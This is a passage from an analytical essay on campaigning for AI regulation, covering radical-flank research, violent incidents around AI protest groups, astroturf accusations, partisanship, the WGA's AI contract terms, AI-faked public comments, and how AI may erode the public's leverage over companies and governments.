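In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson, Cathy Rogers and James Özden analysed YouGov surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

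The researchers had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other events, such as the United Nations climate summit then taking place in Egypt, could explain part of this small rise. But the result fits with three earlier surveys of about 2,000 people each, which Social Change Lab commissioned around the Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion protests of spring 2022. Those surveys found that disruption did not reduce support for climate policies.

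Experiments give better evidence about cause and effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two in 2022, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied their description of the movement's other activists. People supported the moderate group more when the other activists used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison.

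In these experiments, radical demands without radical tactics did not produce this effect. That is a problem for the common argument that PauseAI's call for a pause makes milder proposals, such as transparency rules, look reasonable, although politicians may respond to bargaining positions differently from members of the public.

They also don't show that extreme tactics help a movement as a whole. In a 2020 paper with Chloe Kovacheff, Feinberg and Willer found that tactics such as vandalism and blocking roads made people less supportive of the movements that used them. Both findings can be true if radicals lose support while a more moderate group gains some, which happens only if people see the two groups as separate.

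Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for half a century before Just Stop Oil existed, so most people could tell the two apart. AI groups lack that history, and someone who hears that activists have blocked an office door may not know whether they came from PauseAI, Stop AI or Stop the AI Race. People are much less likely to blame a nurses' union or a church for another group's behaviour, which is another reason for safety campaigners to work through organisations that people already know.

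### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in its San Francisco offices to stay inside because it believed a man wanted to harm its staff. He had previously been associated with Stop AI, a group that had blocked the entrance to the offices. Stop AI said the man, one of its founders, had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. His statements had also made the group fear he might get a weapon, so it warned the police and the AI companies. The group restated its commitment to nonviolence. Nobody at OpenAI was hurt.

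A more serious incident followed in the early hours of 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to the first man, on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued.

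The man accused of the firebombing had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack, but many people outside the field joked about it on social media, and one asked how to contribute to a bail fund.

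Some people conclude that warnings of extinction are dangerous in themselves. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide that violence is justified, and careless language makes this more likely. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying people should respond to the AI race by burning down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

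Transformer's article favours the opposite view, that political organising gives angry people something lawful to do. It notes that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without the violence against oil executives that one might expect. But climate activists usually describe damage that builds up over many years, whereas some AI researchers say that everyone could be dead within ten years. Someone who believes that has less reason to wait for an election, so the comparison is less reassuring if timelines are short.

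The accused man's history doesn't clearly support either view. He had found a lawful group and still allegedly attacked a house. But he sent only 34 messages in two years, about one every three weeks, which is far less involvement than having a role in a local chapter and friends who might notice a change.

Campaigners also can't remove the alarm by staying quiet. By September 2026, Altman was warning that people could lose control of the future to AI, and Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing was estimating the odds of extinction. Another protest group therefore adds less to public fear than it would have in 2023, and the case for giving frightened people a peaceful way to respond is stronger. Groups can reduce the remaining risk by banning threats on their chat servers and reporting dangerous members, as Stop AI did.

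No pollster appears to have measured support for AI regulation just before and after either incident. The midterm results seven months after the firebombing show no obvious lasting backlash, but this is weak evidence because most voters were thinking about prices and power bills. A deadly attack could have a very different effect from one in which nobody was hurt.

### Accusations of manufactured protest

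Critics have called the movement astroturf, as Leicht warned they would. Transformer reports that Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, has described efforts to communicate the risks of AI as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". In September 2026 a few dozen people marched in San Francisco to ask the city to declare an emergency over AI. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, republished a conservative column which claimed that the marchers' custom T-shirts and carefully chosen message suggested this was not a grassroots movement.

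T-shirts show that someone planned the march, which is true of almost every march, but not that anyone paid the marchers or that they were insincere. A few dozen people would also be a small crowd for wealthy donors to have paid for.

The accusation is more plausible against election spending. Anthropic was a major donor to the nonprofit behind Public First, so a large part of the money for AI regulation came from a company that the regulation would affect. Public First can't honestly present that money as a sign of public support. PauseAI can claim public support much more credibly because its budget is tiny.

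It is hard to find a decision that these accusations changed. Councils kept turning down data centres in 2026, because council members can usually tell whether the people in the room live in the town. Legislators in Washington can't check this as easily, so a national campaign that relies on mass emails is more vulnerable to such accusations.

### Whether AI becomes a party issue

American voters have not yet split over AI as they have over the climate. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. The gap closed because Democrats became much more worried, and if the trend continues they will soon be clearly more worried than Republicans.

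People agree even more about data centres. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Rogers notes that Republicans, Democrats and independents all rejected the idea of a local data centre. In Britain, *UK Compass* surveyed 2,774 adults and found that people wanted more active regulation of AI, with broadly similar views across demographic groups.

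Politicians and campaign groups are further apart than voters are. Democrats ran most of the successful campaigns against the industry's allies in November. The best-known partners in the October walkout, such as the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March, are progressive organisations. The column that Welborn republished blamed "leftists" for earlier episodes of mass hysteria and linked to a report that Trump had called the panic over AI the next climate change hoax.

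Voters can follow their leaders on such questions. In 1997 almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, but by 2008 the parties were more than 30 points apart. Opinion can also split much faster. In 2020 Americans divided along party lines over the dangers of Covid within months, and a president who attacks AI safety by name could speed up a similar division over AI. The speed is important because a split that took eleven years would hardly matter if the decisive period ended by 2030.

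An early split would make a federal testing law harder to pass, because the law will probably need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Public pressure helped defeat the 2025 ban on state AI laws partly because Bannon and other conservatives joined in. A Republican senator would find it easier to vote for a testing law at the request of churches and family groups, like those that signed the March declaration, than at the request of the organisations that led the walkout.

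## Whether AI weakens the leverage that protest relies on

A senator listens to churches partly because their members vote, and a company listens to its engineers because they are hard to replace. Some researchers expect AI to weaken this kind of dependence, which would make protest much less effective.

### Why governments and companies need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve ordinary people tolerably well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also can't function without human labour, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. For over a century, about 60% of American economic output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would go to whoever owned the AI systems.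 Strikes and boycotts would then exert less pressure, because workers would have little labour to withhold and consumers would have less money to spend.

Governments also need people to enforce their orders. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, which thousands of protesters had surrounded, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A government with automated weapons would not have to worry about such refusals. Kulveit and colleagues add that it might use AI to predict unrest and shut it down early.

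In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this future to countries that live off oil or minerals. A government funded by natural resources has little financial reason to build schools or listen to taxpayers. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. But from 1971 to 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they feared a revolt. They think advanced AI would give governments much less reason to fear one.

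Jedlička objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people will organise against AI as they come to see it as a threat, and that this could slow or reverse its spread. The campaigns against data centres support this view, since residents began them while AI was still far from replacing most workers. But people can resist effectively only while they still have leverage, so his objection is also a reason to act early.

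### Using leverage before it goes

If employers and governments will soon need people less, protesters should make their demands now, though companies and governments might take back their concessions once they no longer need people as much. Drago and Laine make this point about autocrats, who can return to repression once a revolt no longer threatens them. Oman is a partial counterexample, because child deaths there kept falling for decades after the government had defeated the main rebellion by 1976. But the sultan, unlike an automated state, still needed Omanis to run the country.

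How long a concession lasts can therefore matter more than how soon people win it. Suppose workers will have leverage for five more years. They can get a voluntary promise today, which their employer will break as soon as it can replace them, or they can spend two years campaigning for a law that has an even chance of surviving for twenty years after their leverage has gone. The promise gives them five years of protection, while the law, if it passes, gives them three years plus an expected ten. The law is therefore the better choice if its chance of passing is above about 38%. If their leverage will run out next year, the promise is better because they would lose their leverage before the campaign could succeed.

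A legislature can repeal a law, so the institutions behind it also matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a competent civil service. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Physical investment can also make a concession last. A farmer who has torn out cages and built a new barn would have to pay to put the cages back, whereas Google could drop its promise on weapons by editing a web page.

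Government payments to people who lose their jobs may be less secure than they look. Kulveit and colleagues point out that recipients depend on the state, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Voters could still punish a government that cut the payments, but they would have one less way to resist a government that stopped holding fair elections.

Unlike most concessions, a limit on AI development delays the technology that would weaken the people who support it. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. A stopgap could still be valuable if people used the extra time to win something more durable.

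### What the Hollywood writers won

The Writers Guild of America struck in 2023, when studios still needed people to write their scripts. The strike lasted 148 days (TheWrap) and ended with a contract that 99% of voting members approved (Michigan Public, 2023).

WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the contract's AI terms. A studio can't hand a writer an AI-written screenplay and pay only the fee for a rewrite. It can't require writers to use AI, and it has to tell them if material it gives them came from AI. But the writers did not win a ban on training AI with their scripts, and the guild only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

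Writers kept these protections at the next negotiation, even though AI had become much better at writing. In April 2026, 90% of voting members approved a new contract (WGA, 2026), which keeps the 2023 protections until May 2030. Studios must now also notify the guild if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, according to its contract summary, but it did not win a guaranteed share of the money. Actors also approved a four-year deal with protections against synthetic performers, without another strike (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

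A strike of about five months won AI rules that should last at least six and a half years. That is a good result even for someone who expects transformative AI by 2030. But the contract controls how studios use AI with the writers they hire, and it does not require them to hire as many writers as before.

Writers have lost a lot of work since the strike. Television writing jobs fell by 1,319, to 1,819, in the 2023–24 season, according to guild figures reported in TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes*. In 2025, 27% fewer members of the guild's western branch reported any earnings than at the 2022 peak, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*.

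The guild blamed the 2023–24 losses on people cancelling cable television, cuts to streaming series and the studios' reluctance to settle the strike, so these figures are poor evidence that AI has replaced writers. They show that workers can win strong rules about a technology and still lose their jobs for other reasons. The guild's leverage will face a harder test in 2030, when the contract ends and studios may be able to make more of their programmes without its members.

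### Who still has leverage

American unions lost much of their strength before modern AI existed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), union membership fell from 20.1% of workers in 1983 to 10.0% in 2025. But unions can still grow. The labour research institute UCLA IRLE (2026) found that California's unions added more than 100,000 workers in 2025. Californian workers went on strike less often than in previous years but protested in many other ways.

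New unions are slow to win a first contract. Half of the groups of workers that unionised in California in 2024 still had none by spring 2026. Someone who wants workers to bargain over AI within two years would therefore do better to support unions that already have contracts, as the writers' union did.

Some workers will also lose their leverage sooner than others. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office work before much physical work, because robots are improving more slowly. If so, electricians may keep their leverage longer than programmers. AI companies need many electricians to build data centres, but building unions have generally supported those projects because they provide jobs, so the unions may not want to use this leverage to slow AI.

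AI companies still need scarce researchers, though perhaps not for long. Their need for permits to build data centres may last longer. A council's power to refuse a data centre comes from the law, so a better AI model does not weaken it, and a company that wants more computing power has to ask for more permits. Congress or a state legislature could take this power away by overriding local planning rules, so people who want to keep it have a reason to defend those rules even when no one has proposed a data centre nearby.

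Customers could keep their leverage after workers lose theirs. In *Preparing the Animal Movement for AGI*, Kankyoku (2026) asks how pressure on companies will work once AI has replaced employees "from retail floors to boardrooms". A restaurant with no staff would still need diners, so a boycott could hurt it as long as the public had money to spend. An AI company that sold mainly to other automated businesses would be much harder for the public to boycott.

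Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil. A country that relied on AI companies as heavily as Norway relies on oil would have less reason to invest in its workers. But Drago and Laine accept in *The Intelligence Curse* that incentives do not determine what a society does, because cultures and institutions change slowly. For now, AI has given some employers a new threat to make, but most employers and every government still depend on people.

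### Letters that nobody wrote

AI has already made one form of public pressure, comments to regulators, easier to fake. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in southern California, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules phasing out gas-powered appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them.

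A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that he had industry ties. When the agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not written the message or did not know about it. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general, LA district attorney to investigate* (2026) reports similar allegations against CiviClick over gas projects in North Carolina.

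Nobody has established how many of the 20,000 comments were fraudulent. Some people may have agreed to send a message that AI had written for them, which is much like signing a form letter. Nobody can be sure that the comments decided the vote, either. Planning Magazine describes them as swaying it, and they could have, since two members changing sides would have reversed the result.

Campaigns could fake public comments before modern AI. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. But AI can word every message differently, so officials can no longer spot a fake campaign by looking for thousands of copies of the same letter.

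Letters from honest campaigners become less persuasive when anyone can easily produce similar ones. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that her voters strongly oppose a plan, and she then gets a thousand different letters against it. If she would be ten times as likely to get them when the opposition is real as when it isn't, she should raise her estimate to 71%. If anyone can easily produce such letters, she might be only one and a half times as likely to get them when the opposition is real, and she should raise her estimate only to 27%. Two hundred residents at a public meeting could still convince her.

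Organisations can also fake a crowd, but it costs more. In 2017 and 2018, a contractor working on behalf of the utility Entergy paid actors about $60 each to attend hearings in New Orleans and support a gas power plant. The city fined Entergy $5 million, but the plant went ahead. Hiring 20,000 actors at that price would cost $1.2 million, and any of them could reveal the scheme to a reporter.

AI makes letters easy to produce, which makes turning up in person more valuable compared with writing. It may also help lobbyists, because an official who distrusts the letters she receives may rely more on people she already knows.

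### Surveillance and organising

Governments can also use AI to make attending protests riskier. Facial recognition can identify people in a crowd, and software can search their messages for plans. The added risk could make each protester's presence more convincing, since it takes more courage to come, but it could also keep away the newcomers a movement needs.

The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard brought activists, researchers and technologists together in December 2024 and again a year later to discuss AI. Participants at the second workshop said that authoritarian governments and large companies were already using AI for surveillance and persuasion. The workshop report, *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026), concludes that movements would lose more by refusing AI than by using it carefully. It also advises groups to assume that they are being watched and to control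 their own AI systems where they can. Having that control is particularly relevant to people campaigning against AI companies, who might otherwise store their plans on those companies' servers.

Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, gives an example from Russia's 2018 elections. Activists used AI to search millions of hours of video from polling stations. The software counted people entering and voting and flagged unusual movements near the ballot boxes, which helped the activists find likely cases of fraud. According to a workshop participant, the government then stopped releasing such footage, which the activists' method depended on.

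Other suggestions were more speculative. Some participants thought AI could identify infiltrators in a movement, but a wrong accusation could split a group as badly as a real infiltrator would. People at the second workshop also asked whether activists should flood legislators with AI-written "constituent messages". Doing so might win one vote, but it would make officials trust the next campaign's genuine letters less.

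There is little evidence yet on whether AI helps movements win. Both workshops collected opinions from people interested in the subject and called for research on results. In a postscript to *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop*, Chenoweth wrote that movements had been slower to adopt AI than governments and companies had. Chenoweth also noted that some participants remembered similar optimism about social media, which may have done movements more harm than good.

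Cheap automation could still help a small group. Kankyoku points out that after years of talking to strangers in the street, animal advocates had recorded fewer promising conversations than the number of people added to the world's population in a day. AI could in principle hold such a conversation with everyone. But people might well trust a campaign less if they learned that the volunteer they had talked to was an AI.

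Participants at the second workshop agreed that AI can't replace personal relationships, which fits McAdam's finding that people who went to Mississippi in 1964 had more friends taking part. AI could take over drafting, translation and record-keeping, leaving organisers more time to meet people. If a new group would otherwise spend half of its first two years on such tasks, AI might let it get ready in one year. Members would still need that year to meet, train and learn to rely on one another.
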